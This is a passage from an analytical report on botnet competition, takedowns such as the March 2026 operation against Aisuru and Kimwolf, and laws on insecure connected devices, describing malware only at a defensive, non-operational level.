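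The decline then suddenly became exponential. Roessler thought the most likely reason was that CodeRedII forced its hosts to reboot after 24 hours, which would also have cleared Code Red from memory. The timing fits only if the first wave of CodeRedII started at about 16:00 UTC on 3 August, several hours before the release date usually given. Counts from a single site are also unreliable for CodeRedII, which mostly attacked addresses near its hosts.

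Better evidence of competition came after CodeRedII stopped, as programmed, on 1 October 2001. Code Red then recovered, still following its monthly cycle. Patching alone could explain why Code Red had declined in August, but not why it recovered after CodeRedII stopped. Competition may not be the whole explanation, however, because Code Red grew stronger with each monthly return and researchers did not know why.

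Someone later released CodeRedII again with a new end date in October 2003. By then, about 80% of its hosts had been cleaned up, following the Blaster outbreak that August. Blaster used a different flaw, so it did not compete with CodeRedII for a way in. But owners who had ignored CodeRedII probably removed it when they cleaned and patched their machines because of Blaster. New releases of CodeRedII followed in 2004 and 2005.

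Blaster also had a direct rival, Welchia, which appeared a week later, entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. A worm like this could in principle permanently reduce the number of vulnerable machines, but Welchia's constant search for new machines overloaded many of the networks it spread through.

### Rivalry among Mirai's descendants

Mirai shuts down the remote login service it entered through. This keeps out other malware that uses the same service, but only until the next reboot.

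Griffioen (2022), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, used 7,500 honeypots and a network telescope to study how Mirai's variants competed. Griffioen used a weakness in Mirai's random-number generator to work out when each device was infected. Once a variant was established in a provider's network, it usually kept the largest share of the infected devices there. This resembles the case in the model where the established strain wins, but the variant's password list may also have suited that provider's devices particularly well.

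New passwords could greatly increase the number of devices a variant infected. A variant called Masuta added the factory login of an old video recorder and grew from 810 devices to 3,455 in one day, with all the new ones in Vietnam. Another variant, Akuma, had 17 logins that no other variant used and was concentrated in Japan. Differences like these let several variants coexist, much as separate networks do in Sahneh and Scoglio's model. But many operators copied passwords from one another, which brought their botnets back into competition for the same devices.

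*The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) tracked two later botnets, Hajime and Mozi, for more than eight months and found that they had very little in common, whereas earlier variants had targeted many of the same addresses.

The abstract of Griffioen's *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* concludes that Mirai and its variants would die out without continuous "bootstrapping" (fresh pushes to start new infections). All the variants shrank over time, and larger botnets tended to grow more slowly, with a correlation of −0.16 between size and growth. This correlation is weak evidence for the conclusion, because a botnet fluctuating around a steady size would also grow more slowly when above that size. If the conclusion is right, the model in which operators do the infecting describes these botnets better than the two-strain SIS model. It would also help explain how so many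 variants could exist at once.

### Malware that locks or destroys devices

Hajime, which appeared at about the same time as Mirai, blocked four common entry points on each device it infected. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* (2019), presume that this was meant to prevent reinfection. They had never seen Hajime launch an attack, and some people suspected that its author wanted to protect the devices. An earlier worm, Wifatch, had tried to secure such devices in 2014 and 2015. The security company Symantec acknowledged that Hajime made its hosts safer, but pointed out that it also installed a backdoor through which its author could have turned them into an attack botnet at any time.

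Any protection Hajime gave a device against rival malware was brief. The median Hajime bot lasted about five hours, which Herwig and colleagues take as a sign that devices were often rebooted and reinfected. After a reboot, the device was open to whichever family reached it first.

In March 2018, Hajime's operator added a way to infect MikroTik routers, and the number of active bots doubled almost immediately, to as many as 95,000. Hajime had relied mainly on guessing passwords, as Mirai did, so much of this growth probably came from routers that password guessing could not infect, rather than from devices taken from Mirai.

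BrickerBot, discovered in 2017, damaged insecure devices so that they stopped working. Like the Witty worm, it reduced the number of machines available to infect, at their owners' expense. A disabled device cannot join a botnet, but its owner may replace it with one that is just as insecure.

### Who took the devices that RapperBot lost

The takedown of the RapperBot botnet in August 2025 gave rival botnets a chance to take over the devices it had infected. XLab's *The Most Powerful Ever?* says that police arrested RapperBot's author on 6 August. Hamid's *FBI takes down major botnet but accidentally frees 95,000 devices* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a rival botnet, Aisuru, took more than a quarter of the nearly 95,000 devices freed. It is unclear what happened to the rest.

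Nokia Deepfield (2026), which monitors DDoS traffic, also reports in a presentation for GÉANT's Security Days that Aisuru took over RapperBot's devices. But it estimates that RapperBot had only 30,000 to 50,000 bots, so it is uncertain how many devices were available for Aisuru to take over.

FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets after large-scale C2 disruption* describes Aisuru as expanding to fill the gap RapperBot left, but this was probably a small part of its growth. Nokia Deepfield estimates that Aisuru had 300,000 to 500,000 bots, so 24,000 captured devices would be at most 8% of the total. XLab links Aisuru to an operation in which attackers gained more than 100,000 routers by compromising the update server of the manufacturer Totolink. Aisuru would probably have become very large even if RapperBot had kept all its devices.

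### The contest over Kimwolf's pool

Synthient disclosed Kimwolf's method on 2 January 2026. By March, several other botnets had copied it and were competing for the same devices, Krebs on Security reports. That month, the authorities seized the servers of one of them, JackSkid, and of three other botnets. At nearly the same time, researchers at Nokia Deepfield found a new Mirai variant that removed rival malware from devices, according to FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues*. Security Affairs' *IoT Botnet C0XMO Adds Competitor-Killing Capability* describes a botnet that also deletes the settings its rivals use to restart themselves, which could otherwise let them return after their programs had been stopped.

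Botnets with different names may share operators rather than compete. Krebs on Security reports that Aisuru's operators used it to start Kimwolf in October 2025. Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* (2026) found that both botnets used the same server in June and July 2026 to install the same proxy program on other devices in people's homes. Bitsight thinks the same people may run both, in which case a device that moves from Aisuru to Kimwolf stays under their control.

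### Whether competition limits the total

The number of infected devices rose sharply while these botnets were competing. In a June presentation, Nokia Deepfield (2026) reports that the number of devices active in DDoS botnets on a given day grew from one million to eight million in 12 months. Its presentation for GÉANT gives an increase from one million to five million, in a count that includes devices in residential proxy networks.

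Competition may still have had an effect that these figures don't show, because the pool of exploitable devices was growing too. Nokia Deepfield estimates that 100 to 200 million devices became exploitable once attackers could get behind home routers. With so many uninfected devices available, operators had less need to take infected ones from each other. The total might also have grown faster if rivals had not been deleting each other's malware.

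There is little evidence that rivalry keeps the total number of infected machines low. It can lower the total if the winning malware is easier to remove, closes the flaw permanently or destroys the device, but no measured case clearly shows a lasting reduction from any of these. Rivalry also gives operators a reason to look for devices that nobody else can reach, as one of Mirai's operators did with home routers in November 2016.

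Counting only one malware family can make infections seem to be falling when another family has taken over the machines. Code Red declined rapidly in August 2001, but many of the machines it lost had probably caught CodeRedII.

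## What takedowns achieve and what grows back

After police arrested RapperBot's author in August 2025, the infected devices stayed vulnerable, and a rival botnet took over some of them. Because a takedown can stop an operator without fixing the devices, how long its effect lasts depends on what it does to the infected devices and to others that are vulnerable.

### Four kinds of action

Police often begin by seizing the control servers, or the domains that lead to them, as defenders did with Conficker's domains. They may also arrest the botnet's operators. A removal order sent through the botnet's control channel makes each bot delete the malware. Network operators can also block traffic, for instance by dropping everything sent to a control server's address.

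| Action | Infected hosts | Vulnerable pool |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing control servers or domains | Still infected, but without orders until the operator regains contact | Unchanged |
| Arresting operators | Still infected, and accomplices or rivals may take over | Unchanged |
| Ordering bots to remove the malware | Clean, if they are online and the command works | Unchanged, unless the command also closes the way in |
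| Blocking traffic | Still infected, but cut off where the block applies | Still vulnerable, but harder to reach behind the block |

None of these actions repairs the flaw, so in the SIS model, malware that spreads without help grows back after a cleanup. In the earlier example, with b = 0.5 and g = 0.1 per day, the infected share settles at 80% of the pool. Suppose a removal order cleans 99% of the infected hosts in one day. The infected share falls to 0.8%, but it returns to 40% in eleven and a half days and continues toward 80%. If owners instead permanently close the flaw on half of all the hosts, the infected share settles at 30%. Closing it on more than 80% of them would end the outbreak.

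Seizing servers does more against a botnet like Kimwolf than against a worm like Conficker. Kimwolf's operators infected devices from their own servers, so seizing those servers stops new infections as well as commands. The first two variants of Conficker kept spreading without any server.

### GameOver Zeus, Emotet, Mozi and PlugX

GameOver Zeus had no central server to seize, because its bots passed orders and each other's addresses around a peer-to-peer network. In June 2014 the FBI and its partners fed the bots false addresses that led them to defenders' machines, and blocked the bots' fallback domains. US prosecutors charged the alleged leader, who was in Russia, but could not arrest him. A new version without the peer-to-peer network appeared within weeks, and its operators had to build up a new set of bots. Cleaning most of the old hosts took longer. Late that year, Asghari and colleagues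 counted 1.9 million GameOver Zeus addresses over six weeks.

Emotet spread mainly through email attachments. In January 2021, police in several countries seized its servers and used them to send infected computers a file that deleted the malware in April. Emotet returned before the end of the year, after another botnet, TrickBot, began installing it on computers. The cleanup didn't prevent new infections, because people could still open malicious attachments and some of Emotet's operators were evidently still free.

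Someone shut down Mozi, a peer-to-peer botnet of routers and similar devices, in August 2023 by sending its bots an update that switched off most of their functions. The update had a valid digital signature, so it came from the operators or someone with their key. ESET, the security company that analysed it, suspected the operators or Chinese authorities who had obtained their cooperation. The replacement program stayed on the devices and blocked some of the routes by which they could be infected again, which would have stayed open if the bot had only been deleted.

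PlugX is a remote-control program that Chinese state hackers have used for years, and one version copied itself to USB sticks. Its operators abandoned that version's control address, but infected computers kept trying to contact it. Sekoia, a French security company, took over the address in 2023 and turned it into a sinkhole. In 2024, French police used the malware's built-in self-delete command to remove it from infected computers. The FBI then did the same for computers in the United States under court orders. No operator remained to rebuild the botnet, but computers that were offline could not receive the command, and infected USB sticks could still spread the worm again.

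Two smaller botnets also partly survived disruption by the US government in early 2024. One, KV, consisted mainly of old routers in homes and small offices. According to SC Media's *JDY botnet expands, enabling rapid exploitation of disclosed vulnerabilities*, a part of KV named JDY became an independent network and grew from 650 devices to more than 1,500. Its operators use it to search for vulnerable systems shortly after a flaw becomes public. The other botnet was built on Moobot, a variant of Mirai. More than two years after the disruption, *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, 2026) described an exposed server with Moobot's source code and records of active attacks.

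### The March 2026 operation

On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which together had infected more than three million devices. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes the seizure of domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure to prevent further infections and limit or end the botnets' attacks. It mentions no attempt to remove malware from the devices.

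Private companies had also been blocking traffic. Lumen, which runs a large internet backbone, told The Hacker News (2026) that it had cut off nearly 1,000 control servers used by Aisuru and then Kimwolf. Such a block stops only traffic that crosses the company's own network. Lumen researcher Ryan English called Kimwolf "incredibly resilient". Lumen also measured the two less familiar botnets and found that JackSkid averaged more than 150,000 daily victims in the first two weeks of March, peaking at 250,000 on 8 March, and Mossad averaged more than 100,000.

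JackSkid's operator returned within days, but with far fewer control addresses. Before the operation, Nokia Deepfield and Comcast (2026) had found at least 98 of these addresses behind six domains. Afterwards, several of the domains no longer existed and most of the addresses had stopped accepting connections. On 23 March the researchers found a new version that used five control addresses. Bots that knew only the old domains could not have learned the new addresses, so the operator probably had to infect many devices again.

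The new version found its servers through the Ethereum Name Service, a directory stored on a blockchain (a public record that no single company controls). A court can order a registrar to hand over an ordinary domain, but no registrar can delete an entry in this directory. Defenders can still read the entry, and hosting companies can shut down the servers it points to, which forces the operator to set up another server and change the entry.

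A botnet using JackSkid's code soon reached about JackSkid's former size. XLab had noticed a new family, Dysphoria, in March, and *Botnet Rising Star* (2026), by XLab and CNCERT, China's national cyber incident response centre, connects it to JackSkid and an older family. Paganini's *Dysphoria Botnet Uses Blockchain Domains to Hide C2 Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Dysphoria had about 200,000 devices by July. Some of them relayed traffic to the control servers, which made those servers harder to find. The size comparison is rough because Lumen counted JackSkid's daily victims, while XLab estimated the whole Dysphoria botnet. It is also unclear how many of Dysphoria's devices had belonged to JackSkid.

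Kimwolf's developers had prepared for a takedown before March. Unit 42 (2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, found a version on 3 February that also used the Ethereum directory and had a backup server on Tor, a network that hides a server's location. The developers had added the backup in response to attempts to take down their servers in December 2025. Bada (2026) writes in *Boîtiers Android TV* that the authorities thought they had broken the botnet, although this version had been running since February.

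Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* (2026) reports that Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man in May. US prosecutors accuse him of developing and running Kimwolf. US authorities also seized services that supported 45 DDoS-for-hire platforms, whose customers pay to have a target attacked. At least one of these platforms had worked with Kimwolf.

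### What happened to the attacks

Cloudflare has the best available series on DDoS attacks, which counts those it blocks for its customers. The quarterly totals come from The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026). The counts of very large attacks (above one terabit per second) come from SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare says 1 Tbps DDoS attacks grew sixfold in the second quarter* (2026) and Cloudflare's third-quarter report.

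| 2026 | Attacks above 1 terabit per second | All network-layer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 130 | 10.0 million |
| April to June | 805 | 13.2 million |
| July to September | 251 | 18.2 million |

Cloudflare (2026) suggests in its third-quarter report that the March operation may explain the fall in very large attacks from 805 to 251. But the operation took place twelve days before the end of the first quarter, so its effect should have been strongest in the second, when these attacks increased sixfold. The third-quarter count of 251 was also higher than the 219 that SiliconANGLE gives for the last quarter of 2025, when Aisuru and Kimwolf were setting records.

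Other events could explain the later fall at least as well. In its half-year report, Cloudflare (2026) reports that attack traffic peaked in April and then declined, possibly because of Operation PowerOFF. In that operation, authorities in 21 countries targeted more than 75,000 users of DDoS-for-hire services, took down 53 domains and arrested four people. The Kimwolf arrest and the seizures announced with it came in May.

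Attackers also changed their methods. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends small requests to other people's servers with the victim's address forged as the sender, and the servers send much larger replies to the victim. This doesn't require a large botnet. In the second quarter, Mirai's share of all attacks halved, while one type of reflection attack, which abuses a Windows directory protocol, grew rapidly. That type almost vanished in the third quarter. Cloudflare does not break down the largest attacks by method. If many of the 805 very large attacks were reflections, we could learn little about infected devices from their rise and fall.

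Another possibility is that the large botnets broke into smaller ones. Kimwolf's record attack and the botnet's estimated size imply that each device sent an average of 15 megabits per second. At that rate, an attack of one terabit per second needs about 67,000 devices, and an attack of one gigabit per second needs 67. Splitting a botnet among several operators would therefore make huge attacks rarer but could make small ones more frequent. In the third quarter, 98% of attacks stayed below one gigabit per second, which Cloudflare says is more than enough to overwhelm a server or website.

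Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) supports this explanation but gives much of the credit to dozens of proxy companies that had earlier closed the opening Kimwolf used. They did so after Synthient disclosed the method in January, and this helped split Kimwolf into smaller, more manageable pieces.

The number of attacks also doesn't measure infections, because a bot that receives no orders is still infected. In June, three months after the operation, Nokia Deepfield reported a record number of devices active in DDoS botnets. Traffic that Cloudflare attributes to Mirai variants reached 57 petabytes in August, about a fifth of the network-layer attack traffic it blocked that quarter. The March operation disrupted four operators' control of their devices, but no published count shows that it reduced the number of infected devices worldwide.

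### SocksEscort and Sality

Small, quiet botnets can escape a takedown for much longer. SocksEscort, which sold access to other people's internet connections through infected routers, ran for about 16 years before US and European authorities closed it in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *DoJ dismantles botnet made of 360,000 infected routers and IOT devices* (2026) reports that the botnet included 369,000 devices in 163 countries over its lifetime, but only about 8,000 infected routers in February 2026.

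The gap between the two totals suggests that the operators kept replacing routers they lost. If SocksEscort had always contained 8,000 devices, the operators would have replaced all of them about 46 times, and the average device would have stayed for around four months. This is only an illustration, because the network's size surely changed and the larger total may count some routers more than once.

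Authorities seized 34 domains, 23 servers in seven countries and $3.5 million in cryptocurrency. The seizures cut off the customers and the income but did not update the routers, many of which are probably too old to receive updates.

Sality lasted even longer. The U.S. Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* dates this peer-to-peer botnet to 2003. On 31 August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike, working with the FBI and other agencies, redirected its bots to a sinkhole while police in the United States and Europe acted against its domains. As with Conficker, this left the computers infected, and Shadowserver began working with internet providers to notify the owners.

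### XCPE, a botnet that did not spread

On 2 November 2026 Google announced that it and several partners had dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. The boxes came with the malware, and Google's investigators concluded that a Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, had arranged for it to load when the owner first switched on the device. Videostrong then sold access to criminal groups, which installed their own programs for advertising fraud and relaying strangers' traffic, according to Krebs on Security.

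XCPE was a botnet, because a remote operator could control the boxes and install software on them, but infected boxes did not copy the malware to other machines as a worm would. Its reproduction number was therefore zero, so it grew only when people bought more boxes. In a steady state, its size would equal the number of boxes sold each year times the number of years a box stays in use.

The supplier is an obvious weak point in a botnet like this. Google cut its ties with Videostrong, took legal action against the control domains and servers, and says it fixed the weakness that allowed the malware to load. But deleting XCPE from a box already sold may not remove everything the other groups installed, and a factory reset is little help if the malware came preinstalled.

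Google also estimates that the action will cut off more than ten million other compromised devices, because the groups that used XCPE had several ways to distribute their programs. Those other routes could equally help the groups keep some of the devices. Synthient's founder, Benjamin Brundage, considers even the 1.3 million figure very conservative.

### The dispute over remote removal

The most direct remedy is to delete the malware from every infected machine, as the FBI did with Qakbot in 2023. This means changing victims' computers, usually before the owners know about the infection.

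In the United States, a company that enters a stranger's computer to clean it risks breaking the law against unauthorised access, so the FBI carries out removals under court orders. Since December 2016, a federal rule has allowed one judge to authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts, without a separate warrant for each. Civil-liberties groups opposed the change, partly because it let police enter the computers of people not suspected of anything.

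A US judge cannot authorise changes to a computer in another country. Emotet's bots in many countries downloaded the removal file from police-controlled servers, so it is unclear whose law applied to each deletion. Sekoia avoided this problem with PlugX by letting each country decide whether to clean the computers in its territory.

The technical objection is that a cleanup can disable devices. If it disabled one in 10,000, cleaning three million would disable 300, and some of those might control a machine or monitor a patient. Carhart and Hoff's warnings about careless cleanups in factories apply even more when the people running the cleanup cannot see what the computer is used for. The risk is lower when the malware has its own deletion command, as PlugX did, because investigators can test that command and don't have to install new software. Cleaning infected USB sticks as well would have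 been more intrusive because it would have altered devices that also held the owners' files.

Asking owners first often fails, as it did with the email warnings about Mirai and with some of Conficker's victims, though owners might reasonably object to not being asked. Other people, such as the targets of DDoS attacks, bear much of the harm. An abandoned botnet is also dangerous because a criminal who obtains its control address could take over every machine that still contacts it, again without the owners' consent.

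The case for removal is strongest when warnings have failed, the deletion command is well tested and the machine is unlikely to be reinfected soon. PlugX met these conditions fairly well. Deleting Mirai from a camera that is open to the internet with its factory password carries the same risk of damage for almost no benefit, because the camera would soon be reinfected unless someone also changed the password or blocked access from outside.

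Changing a device's settings is more intrusive than deleting malware, though it may do more good. When the FBI removed the KV malware from American routers, it also made temporary changes to prevent reinfection. Owners could undo these changes by restarting the router, which left them in control of it but exposed it to reinfection if it had no other protection.

### What makes a takedown last

Central control makes a botnet easier to disrupt, but the disruption is brief if the operator can replace what defenders seize. JackSkid's operator replaced seized domains with a blockchain entry in four days. Operators cannot so easily replace a proxy company whose pool contains millions of customers' devices, or a factory that installs their malware. Defenders gain more from closing those routes, if the company that controls them cooperates or a court can compel it to.

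Arrests matter most when only a few people have the skill and the motive to rebuild. The alleged leader of GameOver Zeus avoided arrest, and a new version appeared within weeks of the takedown. But arresting Mirai's creators could not stop others from using code that anyone could download, and imitators had copied Kimwolf's method before the police acted. According to Krebs on Security, investigators' other main suspect in the Kimwolf case is a 15-year-old in Germany, which suggests that a newcomer needs little experience or money.

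A takedown is most likely to last if the machines cannot be infected again. The proxy companies' patches in January 2026 came closest to this, because they put millions of vulnerable TV boxes out of attackers' reach without requiring the owners to do anything. The protection lasts only while every large proxy service keeps the flaw patched.

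## Laws and standards for insecure connected devices

A takedown can end a botnet, but shops and online marketplaces keep selling cameras, routers and TV boxes that the next operator can infect. Since 2020 several governments have set security rules for these products. Most of the rules apply only to new sales, so the devices already in people's homes stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

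### Why the market sells insecure devices

The usual argument for regulation starts from the premise that owners lose little when their cameras join a botnet. The cameras still record, and the target of the DDoS attack bears the damage. Economists call harm to someone outside the sale an externality. Owners can lose more when their devices are used as residential proxies, because police may trace a stranger's crime to the owner's address, but few owners know about that risk.

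The manufacturer bears little of the cost either. It has already been paid when an attacker finds a flaw, and each further year of updates adds expense but no revenue. Liability law rarely changes this. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies from December 2026, covers defective software, but it compensates only individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a company whose website went down cannot claim under it.

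Buyers also cannot see how secure a device is. Two cameras may look the same although only one will receive updates for five years. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described this problem in the used car market. When buyers cannot tell good products from bad, they will not pay extra for good ones, and sellers stop offering them. The victims of attacks cannot pay for better security themselves either, because they would have to find and bargain with millions of camera owners before an attack.

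Suppose that better security adds $2 to the price of a camera and prevents $1 of harm to its owner and $3 of harm to other people. The security is worth having, but a buyer who thinks only of their own interests will choose the cheaper camera, even if perfectly informed. Labels inform buyers but don't make them pay to protect strangers, so the argument supports minimum requirements as well as labels. It doesn't show how strict the requirements should be, since requiring the better camera would do more harm than good if it cost $5 more.

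*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, gives similar reasons. Its preamble names two main problems: products have poor security, including inconsistent updates, and buyers lack information. One of its requirements directly addresses the externality by obliging products to minimise the harm they do to services that other devices and networks provide.

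### What the rules require

| Rule | Passwords | Updates | Reporting | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, January 2020 | Unique to each device, or the user sets a new one before first use | No requirement | No requirement | State attorney general and local prosecutors |
| United Kingdom, 29 April 2024 | No shared default or easily guessed passwords | Maker publishes a minimum period of its own choosing | Maker publishes a contact for reports of flaws | Fines up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue |
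| EU radio equipment rules, August 2025 | Standards call for access control and safe default passwords | Standards call for a secure way to update, with no minimum period | No duty to notify authorities | National authorities can order products off the market |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, December 2027 (reporting since September 2026) | Secure default settings and access control | Normally at least five years, free of charge | Maker reports exploited flaws and severe incidents to authorities | Recall, and fines up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
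| US router listing, 23 March 2026 | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement | No authorisation for new foreign-made models |

California's law requires "reasonable" security features, and following the password rule is one way to comply for devices with a login that outsiders can reach. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so the target of an attack cannot sue under it.

The UK law covers most consumer products that connect to a network, but not ordinary laptops and desktop computers, medical devices or smart meters. According to the government's guidance for businesses, *Regulations*, the Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces it in a "pragmatic and proportionate" way. The *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023) define the support period as the minimum time, with a stated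 end date, for which the maker will provide security updates. A maker can comply by announcing a very short period. The rule helps buyers who compare dates, but it doesn't protect a camera after its support period ends.

A ban on shared factory passwords addresses the weakness that Mirai first used, but not the router flaw behind its peak in November 2016, which only an update could fix. The ban may not cover the TV boxes that Kimwolf infected either, because their maintenance feature required no password.

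The Cyber Resilience Act is broader. It bars makers from selling a product with a known exploitable flaw and requires them to turn on automatic security updates by default where practicable. Products on its "important" list must pass a stricter assessment before sale. These include home routers and security cameras, but the list does not mention streaming boxes.

The main duties of the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027 and its reporting duties from 11 September 2026, according to Better Regulation's copy of the legal text, *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024). NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that the reporting duties began on schedule. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must notify a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (Ravia and Hammer, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take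 Effect on September 11*, 2026). The deadline is 24 hours, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The maker must also tell affected users, and if it fails to, the response team may do so.

Until December 2027 the EU relies mainly on its radio equipment rules, which cover internet-connected devices with Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a mobile connection. The rules require these devices to protect personal data and not to harm the network. Technical standards turn these requirements into tests of passwords and updates. The European Commission accepted the standards, but a maker cannot rely on them to show that a product complies if the owner is allowed to go without a password.

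### Labels

Singapore introduced a four-level security label for connected devices in October 2020. The lowest level requires a maker to avoid shared default passwords, supply updates and accept reports of flaws. At the highest level, a testing laboratory also tries to break into the device. The label is voluntary for most products, but Wi-Fi routers sold in Singapore must reach at least the lowest level.

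Japan's label, JC-STAR, dates from March 2025 and also has four levels. At the lower two, makers declare that their own products comply. Since April 2020, Japan's technical rules for equipment that connects directly to a telecom network have required access control, a prompt to change the factory password and a way to update the software.

In 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules for a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark. The company chosen to run the scheme withdrew in December 2025, which left the label's launch in doubt.

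The body that runs a voluntary label can withdraw the label from a product but cannot stop its sale, and a careless manufacturer can choose not to apply. Singapore avoids these problems for routers by making the lowest level of its label a minimum requirement.

### The American rule on foreign routers

The FCC must authorise most network equipment before companies can sell it in the United States. In March 2026 the FCC (2026) announced it would no longer authorise new models of consumer routers produced abroad, unless the defence or homeland security department approved them. Production here includes design and development as well as assembly. The government cited hacking campaigns that used compromised routers to attack American communications, energy and water systems.

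The rule requires special approval for foreign-made routers, including those with automatic updates. An American-made router needs no such approval, even if it has a shared password. Applicants must disclose their ownership and supply chains and explain how they will move production to the United States, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Announces First Conditional Approvals After 'Router Ban' Rollout* (2026). Netgear and Adtran received the first approvals for routers in April. Oberoi (2026), in *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers*, reports that ASUS had obtained approval until March 2028, while TP-Link still had none in September. Zyxel and EnGenius have also received approvals, according to Telecompaper's *FCC awards conditional exemptions to Zyxel and EnGenius consumer routers*.

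Companies can still sell models that the FCC authorised earlier, even insecure ones, and owners can keep using them. The rule may help against espionage, but it is not designed to remove the weaknesses that botnets have used.

### Cost, innovation and imports

The cost of a security rule depends on what it requires. Giving each camera its own password adds a step at the factory. Updates are a fixed cost, since a company needs the same programmers whether it has sold a thousand cameras or a million. If five years of updates cost $1 million, they add $1 to the cost of each camera for a company that sells a million, and $100 for one that sells ten thousand. Strict update rules therefore favour large manufacturers and may drive some small ones out of the market. Buyers lose out when that happens, though companies that cannot afford to maintain their products are also the most likely to abandon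 them.

Router companies expected the American router rule to disrupt most vendors and doubted that production could move to the United States soon, Broadband Breakfast reports. Even replacing a memory chip in an older model now requires a waiver. With components in short supply, the FCC has granted several waivers that last until June or September 2027, according to Mondaq's *FCC Allows Limited Hardware Changes to Covered List Routers*.

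Critics also fear that detailed rules will tie makers to today's designs. To avoid this, the Cyber Resilience Act sets aims, such as an "appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks", and leaves the method to the maker. This makes compliance harder to judge than under the British password rule, which an inspector can test in minutes, because two competent engineers could disagree about what is appropriate. The European Commission's guidance on the act runs to more than 80 pages and is not binding, though Jones Day expects authorities to follow it. The act also exempts free and open-source software that its developers do not sell or otherwise profit from, which protects some of the people least able to pay for compliance.

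Imports are a harder problem for these laws, because many of the worst devices come from companies with no office in the countries that regulate them. The EU makes others in the supply chain responsible. An importer may sell only products that comply and must put its own contact details on them or their packaging. A shop that has reason to think a product doesn't comply must stop selling it. A company that sells an imported device under its own brand takes on the manufacturer's duties. All of them must be able to name their suppliers for ten years, so that inspectors can trace products that don't comply back through the supply chain.

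These duties should work reasonably well against established retailers, but they work less well when a customer orders directly from a seller abroad or when a seller reopens an online shop under a new name. Paperwork will not deter a company willing to ship TV boxes with malware already installed, as the maker of the XCPE boxes allegedly did. Customs checks and pressure on marketplaces can reduce such sales but are unlikely to end them.

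### Why rules on new sales act slowly

Suppose that devices leave use at a constant rate and last seven years on average. The share of the old stock still in use t years after a law takes effect is then

e^(−t/7)

If the number of old devices still in use halves every 4.9 years, it takes 16 years to fall to a tenth. At that rate, about 68% of the devices that British households had when their law took effect in April 2024 would still be in use at the end of 2026. Half of the devices that Europeans own in December 2027 would still be in use in late 2032.

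The result depends on how much device lifetimes vary. If every device lasted exactly seven years and sales had been steady, only 29% of the old stock would remain after five years and none after seven. The true share is probably between these figures and the earlier result, but the most vulnerable devices may well stay in use longest. Owners of computers infected with Conficker were apparently less likely than other people to upgrade.

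Sales that escape the law set a floor. Let k be the share of new devices that are still insecure, and suppose that the total number of devices stays the same. The insecure share of all devices after t years is

e^(−t/7) + k (1 − e^(−t/7))

If all devices are insecure at the start and a fifth of new ones do not meet the rules, 59% are still insecure after five years, and the share never falls below 20%. A worm that began with a reproduction number of 5 would therefore never die out, because that requires an insecure share below 20%. With perfect compliance, the share would fall to that level in about 11 years.

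A botnet such as Kimwolf, whose operators infect devices from their own servers, has no such threshold, so each insecure device that goes out of use helps a little. But far more devices are exploitable than botnets use. Nokia Deepfield estimated that 100 to 200 million devices were exploitable from behind home routers. Halving that number would leave at least 50 million, six times the record number active in DDoS botnets on a single day.

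The American restriction on sales could make new routers scarcer or more expensive, and people may then keep their old ones longer. If the average life of a router rose from seven years to nine, 57% of the old stock would still be in use after five years, rather than 49%. There are no figures yet on whether this is happening.

### Reaching the devices already in use

The FCC's rule nearly stopped security updates for foreign routers already in people's homes. In late 2025, the commission had barred manufacturers from altering equipment on its list of security risks, including its software, so adding foreign routers to the list would have blocked their updates. The FCC issued a waiver the same day it added them. *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) explains that the FCC later extended the waiver until at least 1 January 2029. On the seven-year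 assumption, about two thirds of the routers in use in March 2026 would still be running if the waiver lapsed on that date. The responsible office plans to recommend a permanent rule.

Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act generally does not apply to products sold before 11 December 2027 unless they are substantially modified later. The Act's reporting duty still applies to these older products, even if the maker no longer supports them. A company may therefore have to report that criminals are exploiting a flaw in an old camera, but not have to fix it. The duty begins only when the company learns of an attack, so it does not have to search its past products for flaws.

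A recall removes the device itself. The Cyber Resilience Act requires importers and shops to withdraw or recall non-compliant products where appropriate, though again mostly for products sold after December 2027. The Chinese manufacturer Xiongmai announced a recall of some cameras in the United States after the attack on Dyn in October 2016. Recalls depend on owners hearing about them and giving up devices that still work. Many owners of cheap cameras would never hear about a recall, because sellers often do not know who they are.

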